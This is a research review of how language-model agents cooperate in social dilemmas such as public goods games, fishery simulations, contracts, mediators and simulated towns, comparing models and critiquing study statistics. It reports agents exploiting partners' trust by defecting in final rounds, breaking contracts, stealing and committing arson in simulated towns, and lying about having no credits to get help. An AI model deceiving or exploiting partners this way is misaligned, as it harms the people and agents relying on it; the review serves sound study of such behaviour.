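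Two groups of five share a pool of 100 tokens. Each player takes between 0 and 10, and the software triples what is left and divides it among all ten players. If player i takes xᵢ tokens and all ten together take X, player i earns

uᵢ = xᵢ + 3(100 − X)/10.

A token taken is worth 1 to the taker, but a token left in the pool returns only 0.3, so each player does best by taking 10. Each player earns 10 if everyone does this and 30 if nobody takes anything. After seeing what everyone took, players can spend tokens to sanction members of their own group, and each token spent costs the target 2.

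These sanctions are strong enough to restrain a group's own members. A member who takes 10 tokens instead of none gains 7, but loses 8 if the other four each spend 1 token on sanctions. The sanctions have no effect on members of the other group. If the first group takes nothing and all five members of the second take 10 tokens each, members of the first group earn 15 each and members of the second earn 25 each.

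The payoffs in Kumar and colleagues' paper contradict their claim that a group benefits from restraint only if the other group restrains itself too. Members of the restrained group would earn only 10 each if they also took everything. Discipline within a group is therefore worthwhile even if outsiders benefit from it more than members do.

Kumar and colleagues cite human experiments in which sanctions between players cut extraction by 30 to 60 per cent. The language models they tested did not achieve this with sanctions. They measured how far play was from the best collective outcome, on a scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is purely selfish play. After they adjusted for model, prompt and group size, play was about 0.05 further from the best outcome with sanctions than without.

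The average doesn't show whether agents failed to punish heavy takers or punished them without effect. It also doesn't show how agents reacted when members of the other group took too much. Agents could see this overuse but not punish it, so they might have stopped limiting their own use. Only the moves that followed the overuse could show whether they did.

### Repetition and reputation

The CoopEval experiments compare other ways of giving agents a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues gave six models one-shot dilemmas, and only GPT-4o cooperated often. They then added one mechanism at a time to the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and two other dilemmas. In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every mechanism, though the reputation mechanism with less information requires a weaker definition of equilibrium.

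The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which models with higher earnings gradually replaced the others. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
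| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the reputation setup, each player gets a new random partner every round, and the prompt shows how that partner played against others in recent rounds. The average was 0.32, compared with 0.59 when players kept the same partner.

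Models punished partners for defecting but did not reward them for cooperating. They defected against 80 to 100 per cent of partners who had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a player in such a population can gain little by building a good record.

The models cooperated less when a player's record included information about its partner as well as its own moves. In theory this information should help, because without it a player who defects against a known defector looks bad. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation also worked better when the prompt showed fewer past rounds, so the models may have struggled to use a long history.

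The simulation removed models that earned little, so the near-perfect scores in the last column measure how well the remaining models cooperated. They don't show that any mechanism reformed a defector. Users in a market can similarly stop using an agent that does badly, but an insider who has to share a lake with a particular outsider cannot replace it.

### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In CoopEval, the players propose plans and vote on them, and then each player decides whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

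A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. The table shows one player's points under this plan, using the payoffs from the start of the report.

| | Other delegates | Other cooperates without delegating | Other defects without delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect without delegating | 1 | 3 | 1 |

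Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. If the other player refuses, the mediator defects on behalf of the player who delegated, so the one who refused cannot exploit that player. This allows conditional cooperation within a single round, whereas tit-for-tat needs several.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the models' proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, the two weakest models, often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. GPT-4o averaged only 0.24 under mediation, and in some cases it recognised the best move but chose one at random to "stay unpredictable".

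### Contracts that change the payoffs

A contract in CoopEval transfers points between players depending on their moves. The software carries out the transfers, so nobody can sign and then refuse to hand over points. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 1.5 points. If only one defects, the defector's score falls from 3 to 1.5 and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 1.5.

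| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

The contract changes defection from earning one point more than cooperation to earning half a point less, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 1.5 points for defecting and 2 for cooperating. Against a defector, the player gets 1 point for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice, and players who both cooperate never pay.

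Most of the contracts the models proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection, whatever the other players did (81 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 94 per cent in the public goods game). One good proposal was usually enough, because the players voted for it and then accepted it.

Contracts can still divide the gains unequally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 in these games, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Gemini's result varied widely between games, but its score can average above 1 only if others end up with less. A greedy party might therefore do better by writing the contract than by refusing to sign one.

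### Elected leaders without binding powers

A group can also choose a leader to set a common policy. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Four of the eight agents stood as candidates, each with different instructions. A prosocial candidate, for example, valued both its own catch and everyone else's, while a competitive one wanted a large catch for itself and small ones for the others. Each simulated month began with proposals and a vote. The winner's policy then appeared in every agent's prompt, but each agent still chose its own catch in private.

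Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 per cent more in total and lasted 128.6 per cent longer than groups without leaders, averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows results for GPT-4o when the prompt encouraged honesty, from ten runs of each kind of group. The lake regrew at a random rate, and an equal share of the sustainable catch from a full lake averaged 6.25 units.

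| Group | Runs that lasted six cycles | Catch of prosocial leaders or candidates | Catch of competitive leader or candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 0% | – | – |
| Elections, one candidate of each type | 50% | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| Elections, more selfish candidates | 50% | 4.5 | 11.1 |
| Elections, no competitive candidate | 90% | 4.1 | – |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 90% | 4.9 | – |
| Permanent competitive leader | 0% | – | 34.7 |

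Voters mostly chose considerate candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes. Losing an election did not stop a competitive agent from overfishing, because the winning policy was not binding. Prosocial candidates caught no less when they shared the lake with a competitive candidate, so there is no sign that they compensated for its overfishing.

The comparison with leaderless groups also exaggerates the value of voting. Every group with elections included one to three agents instructed to care about others, while the leaderless groups had none. A permanent prosocial leader did as well as the best elections. For GPT-4o, a sensible policy from one agent seems to have helped the others take less, and elections mainly reduced the risk of getting a bad leader.

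### Which measures need the outsider's consent

Insiders can punish an outsider without its agreement if the rules allow them to and the outsider has something to lose. Membership rules can weaken this power, as in the two-group game of Kumar and colleagues, where agents cannot punish the other group. Insiders can also exclude an outsider without its consent, but only if they have control over the resource, which the fishers in the basic version of GovSim lack.

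Contracts and mediators need the outsider's consent. Tewolde and colleagues deliberately chose mechanisms that leave every player free to act as before, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. A self-interested outsider will agree only if it expects to do worse by refusing, which depends on what the insiders would do without an agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an insider without a contract will defect, so the outsider can expect 1 point if it refuses and 2 if it signs. Two insiders can make a similar threat in the three-player public goods game, because they earn the same whether both contribute or both stop. The outsider earns 2 if they contribute but only 1 if they stop, compared with 1.5 under an agreement that all three contribute. The insiders therefore lose nothing by refusing to contribute until the outsider signs. A mediator can make the same threat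 by contributing only if all three players delegate to it.

Carrying out the same threat in the fishery would hurt the insiders. In the earlier example, an outsider that takes 30 tons a month gets 360 tons a year if the four insiders cut their catches to 5 tons each. Under a binding limit of 10 tons for everyone, it would get only 120, so it has a reason to sign only if it believes that the insiders would otherwise let the lake collapse. If they did, each insider would end with about 20 tons instead of the 60 it gets by compensating. When insiders are known to compensate, the outsider therefore gains more by staying out of any agreement.

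This reasoning does not apply to a party that refuses to cooperate whatever the penalty, such as a program that always defects. CoopEval had no such player, so its high score for contracts comes from models that were mostly willing to sign. Adding a player that rejects every proposal would show whether the other models protect themselves or keep cooperating at a loss.

A binding promise of payment needs only the payer's consent. Suppose an insider in the prisoner's dilemma promises to pay 1.5 points if the outsider cooperates. The outsider now does better by cooperating, whatever the insider does, but the insider still does better by defecting. Each ends with 1.5 points, more than the 1 from mutual defection but less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that such one-sided promises do not achieve cooperation in this game. In a group,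 paying a defector to stop could also encourage other members to defect until someone pays them.

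## Differences between developers and model generations

Most of the experiments described so far tested only a few models, and each experiment used its own rules. To compare developers, or successive models from one developer, researchers need to test many models on the same games.

### The 2024 fishery ranking

Piatti and colleagues produced an early ranking of this kind with GovSim. They ran each model 15 times, five in each of the three scenarios, with five copies of the model sharing the resource. The table gives the five models whose groups lasted the full twelve months at least once, and three of the eight whose groups never did. A group that harvests as much as the resource can sustain can reach 120 units in the last column.

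| Model | Surviving runs, out of 15 | Average months survived | Average gain per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 (53.3%) | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 (46.7%) | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 (40.0%) | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 (20.0%) | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 (6.7%) | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 1.3 | 20.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 1.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

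The eight models with no surviving run each emptied the resource within two months on average. The top three are too close to rank because each differs from the next by only one surviving run. The gap between these three and the bottom eight is real, but it probably reflects ability as much as willingness to cooperate, because many of the weaker models also failed GovSim's tests of calculating a sustainable catch.

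OpenAI's models did better with each release, from no surviving runs for GPT-3.5 to eight for GPT-4o. The three Claude 3 models belong to a single generation, and only the largest, Opus, ever sustained the resource. Developers have since replaced every model in the table.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso reported the opposite trend for OpenAI in April 2026, using a different kind of test. In the study, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions in total. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a commons dilemma, a game about diners who split a restaurant bill equally, and a game about going to a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. The other 28 cover coordination, fairness, trust, bidding, bargaining, risk and thinking ahead.

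The models were similar in some of these areas. Coordination success, for example, ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent. Cooperation varied far more, from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives each model's average cooperation rate, in per cent, over the ten cooperation games. It separates the mostly cheaper models from the frontier models because the two sets played against different opponents.

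| Developer | Played other models and fixed strategies | Played only fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3 | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5; 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |
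| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4 | – |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5 | – |
| DeepSeek | V3: 31.0; R1: 36.6 | – |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 | – |

One of Affonso's charts labels these figures as prisoner's dilemma rates, but according to the notes to the full table, they cover all ten games. A higher rate is also not always better for the players. In the "harsh" version of the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 7 points and the other player gets none, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each per round, while two who always cooperate earn 3 each.

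Affonso compares the models with people, who cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas. The human rate also depends on the design of the experiment. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most of the models in that study either changed little or cooperated more when partners changed. The Phi model's rate rose from 28 per cent with a fixed partner to 50 per cent with changing partners.

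### How much the opponents matter

Affonso thinks the 30-point gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude models suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the two groups faced different opponents, and a model that responds to defection by defecting will look less cooperative when more of its opponents defect.

Affonso's counts allow an estimate of the size of this effect. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku 4.5's opponents. Opus itself cooperated in 68 per cent of these rounds and Haiku in 37 per cent. If Haiku had met cooperation as often as Opus did, but had responded to each kind of move as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time, and the gap between the two models would have been 17 points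 instead of 31.

This adjustment may go too far. Opponents such as tit-for-tat cooperate more with a player that cooperates with them, so some of the extra cooperation Opus met was a response to its own behavior. Reporting only Haiku's games against the same fixed strategies would settle the question, and Affonso already has the data.

Comparisons within one column of the table are safer. Anthropic leads only among the frontier models, where the four Claude models are ahead by at least 12 points. Among the cheaper models, Claude Haiku 4.5 comes fourth, behind Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash.

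Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, citing a table that contains only averages and ranges. In the 25 published rates, the developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation between models, and which of Affonso's two experiments a model took part in accounts for about 36 per cent. By chance, sorting 25 models into seven arbitrary groups would explain 25 per cent of the variation on average, while sorting them into two would explain only 4 per cent. The experiment is therefore at least as informative as the developer. Because the two experiments differ in both the models' size and their opponents, the effects of size and opponent can't be separated using these figures.

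### Trends from one generation to the next

Affonso describes a fall in cooperation by OpenAI models from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent across four generations, but the series (GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano) covers three generations and two sizes. Cooperation also fell within each size, from 50.3 to 38.5 to 6.3 per cent for the Mini models and from 15.1 to 1.5 per cent for the Nano models.

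OpenAI's full-size models did not follow this trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 only 23.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 48.4 per cent. The confidence intervals for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 overlap, so there may have been no lasting change. Affonso treats GPT-5.4's rate as a partial recovery and attributes it to the model's size, but GPT-5.3 is also a frontier model and cooperated less than half as often as GPT-5.4.

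Expressing the decline as a ratio also exaggerates its effect on a partner. GPT-4o Mini defected in 49.7 per cent of its moves and GPT-5 Mini in 93.7 per cent, nearly twice as often. Affonso says that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate divided by the rate for a different model, GPT-5 Nano. The change is still large for a partner that depends on cooperation, which falls from about one move in two to one in sixteen.

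Google's Flash models show the cleanest trend in the data, because they belong to the same line and played in the same experiment. Cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 for 2.5 Flash and 56.8 for 3 Flash. Affonso adds that Gemini 3 Pro, at 56.2 per cent, confirms the rise beyond the Flash line. But its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the study, cooperated only 35.7 per cent of the time, which reversed much of the increase. The confidence intervals of the two Pro models do not overlap.

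Anthropic's large models barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), which ran a tournament of prewritten strategies, also found Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost indistinguishable from its predecessor and concluded that the developer mattered more than the generation. This agreement is weaker support than it seems because, as *Not a Monolith* (2026) points out, such tournaments use each developer's own tools to turn its model's strategies into code, which mixes the model's inclination to cooperate with its programming skill. *Not a Monolith* separated the choice of strategy from the coding for Chinese models and found that they differ between laboratories, so a model's country of origin is not a reliable guide to its behavior.

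### Behaviour in the last round

Affonso's prompts include the total number of rounds, which is ten, and the number of the current round, so a self-interested player should defect in the tenth. In the experiments Affonso cites, people cooperate in 10 to 20 per cent of such final rounds. The table shows average cooperation rates, in per cent, for nine of the models in the ten-round cooperation games.

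| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

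In round nine, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated almost equally often. In round ten, Claude's rate stayed the same while Gemini's fell to zero. That round alone accounts for more than a third of the difference between their overall rates.

Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while the Gemini 3 models build trust in order to exploit it at the end. Claude's results could be explained equally well by a failure to consider that the game is ending. Opus 4.6 seldom cooperates after a defection, so most of its cooperation in round ten must have followed cooperation in round nine. It seems to have kept matching its opponent as if the last round were like any other. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot rule out the second explanation.

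OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also defected at the end, dropping from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, so this behaviour is not limited to Google's models. The large Claude models did not all keep cooperating at the end either, as Sonnet 4.5 dropped to 32.2 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have nearly the same overall rate, 69.0 and 70.9 per cent, so an owner who compared only the averages would miss a large change in how they behave at the end.

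*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) supports part of this pattern. It found that Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the final round, while GPT-5.2 reliably defected. Gemini 3's choice depended on the circumstances, whereas Affonso's two Gemini 3 Pro models always defected. The study also warns that a partner who knows which model it faces could time a defection accordingly. Under Affonso's standard payoffs, a partner that defects in round ten against a cooperating Claude gets 5 points instead of 3, and Claude gets 0.

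### Training as an explanation

Affonso attributes these differences to the methods each developer uses to shape its models' conduct, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles. In this account, the models are equally competent at competitive games because all developers train on similar mathematical and logical text.

The main evidence comes from Affonso's comparison of the words models use to explain their moves. Anthropic's models used very similar wording, while OpenAI's varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 used "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 times and GPT-5 Nano 0.2 times. But models that explain their moves in similar words can still behave differently, since Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 30 percentage points less often than Opus.

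The study did not vary how models were trained. Developers change a model's size, data and training methods together and publish few details, so comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Affonso says the cause of Anthropic's consistency cannot be isolated either. Researchers could test the effect of training by running the same games on open models at successive stages of training, before and after the stage that shapes conduct.

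### Models that reason before they answer

Another difference between generations is that many newer models reason at length before answering. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether this reduces cooperation. They began with GPT-4o in a one-round public goods game in which four players each keep or contribute 100 points, and contributions are doubled.

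GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the prompt required five or six written reasoning steps first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent, and at fifteen steps it was 33 per cent. In one trial, the reasoning went from the consequences of each choice to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

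Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each with one model that answers directly and one that reasons first. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 one-round games, and the share of 100 points it gave to a partner who had no points and no say in the split.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 49.6% |
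| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 | 2 | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32.1% |

Every reasoning model in the table cooperated less than its non-reasoning counterpart, but only the OpenAI and Google pairs went from near-universal cooperation to near-universal defection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time with extended thinking. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without extended reasoning.

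Punishment did not follow a consistent pattern across developers. In one game, the model was shown one participant taking points from another and could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the taker. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek-R1 did so in 100 and DeepSeek-V3 in 95.

The last experiment bears directly on how insiders react to an outsider. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from every combination of GPT-4o and o1, and had each combination play a ten-round public goods game 100 times. Groups made up only of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up only of o1 agents earned 740. These figures correspond to the group's combined gain from contributing, which can be at most 4,000 points.

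In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. GPT-4o gradually stopped contributing, and did so faster in groups with more o1 agents, while o1 began to contribute a little more. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50. GPT-4o had a reason to stop contributing at about that level, because when only two of the four agents contribute, each contributor gets back exactly the 100 points it put in.

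Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also saw more free-riding among OpenAI's reasoning models, in the game where agents choose whether to join a group with sanctions. Affonso's data show no consistent drop in cooperation across three pairs of models from the same experiment that differ mainly in whether the model reasons first. Thinking lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation from 39.8 to 39.3 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5 to 26.5 per cent. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated more than V3, at 36.6 per cent compared with 31.0.

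These results may differ because the games had different numbers of rounds. Careful reasoning about a single round leads to the conclusion that defection always yields a higher payoff, but over ten rounds it can also lead to the conclusion that defecting now will reduce later payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* offers preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at distinguishing dilemmas that look alike but reward different strategies. Reasoning may therefore help models adapt to each game, lowering cooperation only where the game rewards defection.

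By 2026, extended reasoning no longer predicted whether a model would defect in one-round games. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models without it, such as Qwen3-30B, defected as consistently as those with it. They speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models.

### When rankings conflict

The same model can rank near the top in one study and near the bottom in another. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varies how many past rounds a model sees, has one of the sharpest contrasts, shown in the table alongside the others. The fishery result for DeepSeek-V3 comes from Curvo and colleagues.

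| Model | Low cooperation | High cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% of moves, ten repeated games (Affonso) | Sustained the resource in every ordinary run (Kulshreshtha and colleagues) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none, one-round games (Tewolde and colleagues) | 69.0% of moves, ten repeated games (Affonso) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% of moves, ten repeated games (Affonso) | 96 of 100 one-round dilemmas (Li and Shirado) |
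| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% of moves, ten repeated games (Affonso) | 100% of moves, prisoner's dilemma (*The Memory Curse*) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 of 100 one-round dilemmas (Li and Shirado) | Sustained the fishery in every run with its own copies |

### Self-interest in the fishery

GPT-5 Mini's two results may both reflect self-interest. Affonso's games have an announced last round, so backward induction favours defecting from the start. In a fishery with no announced end, an agent catches more through restraint. Taking a fair share each month brings 120 tons over a year, while emptying the lake in the first month brings only about 60. In ordinary GPT-5 Mini groups, every agent ended with exactly 120 tons.

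The fishers could also talk to each other and agree on a limit, and all ran on the same model. In Affonso's games, GPT-5 Mini could not talk to the other players and mostly played with players other than GPT-5 Mini.

The instructions might also account for some of the difference. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call the agents in these runs "cooperative" but do not print the prompt, so it is unclear whether the agents were told to cooperate. Their appendix also lists the model as GPT-5.1-mini, not GPT-5-mini, and Affonso did not test GPT-5.1-mini.

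The two tests rank the models differently. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated about three times as often as GPT-5 Mini in Affonso's games, but its groups preserved the resource in only a fifth of ordinary runs. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated six times as often as GPT-5 Mini, but both had perfect scores in the fishery. A company choosing a model to manage a shared water supply would learn little from Affonso's ranking.

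### The effect of a stated goal

The effect of prompts is easier to check in the one-round games, because two of the studies used the same incentives. In Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 300 and the other player gets 0. These are CoopEval's payoffs multiplied by 100. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of Li and Shirado's games but only about half of the time in CoopEval.

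The public goods games in the two studies also match: each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player. In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent after fifteen steps of reasoning. Their prompt sets no goal and describes "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction" as uncertain. In CoopEval, where the prompt instructed it to reason first and to maximise its own points, GPT-4o contributed about 20 per cent of the time.

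Reasoning alone could therefore explain most of GPT-4o's drop, and the stated goal could add to it. The studies also differ in group size and how the model gives its answer, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

Claude's results are easier to compare when sorted by both number of rounds and goal. The sample prompt that Affonso prints includes no goal. The figure for many rounds with a goal comes from the public goods game of Seyedin and colleagues, who told every agent to maximise its own earnings.

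| | One round | Many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No stated goal | Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 of 100 dilemmas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69.0% of moves |
| Told to maximise its own points | Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never cooperated | Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed in every round, giving half its tokens |

Claude defected consistently only when it both played a single round and was told to maximise its own points. This resolves most of the apparent conflict between Affonso and CoopEval. But the model in the top left cell is older, so the difference could come from the model rather than the instruction. Running Sonnet 4.5 in a single round without a stated goal would help separate the two explanations.

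The last of Affonso's ten rounds is suggestive because no further round follows it either. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32.2 per cent of the time in that round, well below its usual rate but well above the near-zero rate in CoopEval. However, it had already played nine rounds against its opponent, which may have affected its choice.

### Wording and history

The conflict over Gemini 2.0 Flash can't be due to opponents, because the model cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of opening rounds in Affonso's games, before it had seen its opponent do anything.

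The presentation of the choice is a more likely cause. Affonso labels the moves with neutral letters and shuffles their order. Li and Shirado describe cooperation as giving points to a partner and always list it first, as Option A. Punishment is also Option A in the two punishment games that offer a choice between options. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in 396 of 400 trials across the four games, so its apparent generosity might partly be a preference for the first option. The other models did not do this. GPT-4o, for instance, chose Option A in only 13 of 100 trials of one punishment game. Repeating the trials with the options reversed would show how much of Gemini's result depends on their order.

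The amount of history in the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, cooperated in 99.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma moves when the prompt included one past round and 25.3 per cent when it included 80. Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated at every history length, and Gemma 3 12B did so in at least 99.9 per cent of its moves. All three answered without reasoning first. How these models compare therefore depends on the number of past rounds in the prompt.

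Llama's perfect record also shows that it can cooperate in a repeated dilemma. Its 19.9 per cent in Affonso's study is an average over ten games, some of which are not prisoner's dilemmas, and over opponents that often defected. A separate figure for Llama in the standard prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent would narrow down the possible explanations.

### The newest models

As of October 2026, there appear to be no published results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game or the fishery. Chen tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, but only on dividing points between members of different groups. Both models gave more to partners who had treated them well.

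Results for slightly older models give little support for extending Affonso's trends. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna paid its fair share in most of Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk games, which would be surprising if cooperation were still falling with each release, although paying in that game is often in a player's own interest. Claude Opus 5 often broke its contracts with an honest partner in Sajja and colleagues' experiments, but it had instructions to maximise its earnings. Affonso's Claude models apparently did not, so the breaches can't show whether Anthropic's newer models have become less cooperative.

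## Long simulations of towns and markets

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers decided which moves the players could make, the payoff of each move and often who would defect. Two companies have published simulations with far fewer restrictions. Emergence AI let groups of agents live in simulated towns for about two weeks, and Andon Labs had agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Nobody told any agent to defect by stealing or breaking its word.

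### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five towns with ten agents each. In four of them, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents.

The agents had to keep earning energy to survive, and they could give each other credits. Each agent kept a log of events, a diary and notes on its relationships with the others, so it could remember a thief for days. A proposal that won 70 per cent of the vote could add a rule, or sanction or permanently remove an agent. The town's rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software let agents punch, steal and set fire to buildings.

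The researchers work for Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, describes as an enterprise AI startup. A company that sells AI to businesses has a commercial interest in how those businesses judge the risks of autonomous agents.

Akkil and colleagues counted each successful punch, theft or act of arson as a crime, but not failed attempts, threats or lies. The table gives the crime totals from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own summary, and the number of agents still alive at the end.

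| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

A low crime total does not mean the agents cooperated. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly ever attacked each other, but all ten died within a week because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes, and all of them survived. Grok's agents committed fewer crimes than Gemini's in total, but their town lasted only about four days, and their daily crime rate was about the same.

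The company ran each town several times but does not say how many, and it published figures from one run of each. It reports that the general outcome was the same every time but the figures varied.

### Lies about being poor

Claude's town looks less harmonious once lies are included. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the agents' messages and diaries for deception, then checked its findings against the record of how many credits each agent held. In the most common confirmed lie, an agent that still had credits told several others that it had none left and would shut down unless somebody sent it one. This is a way of free-riding on the others' willingness to help.

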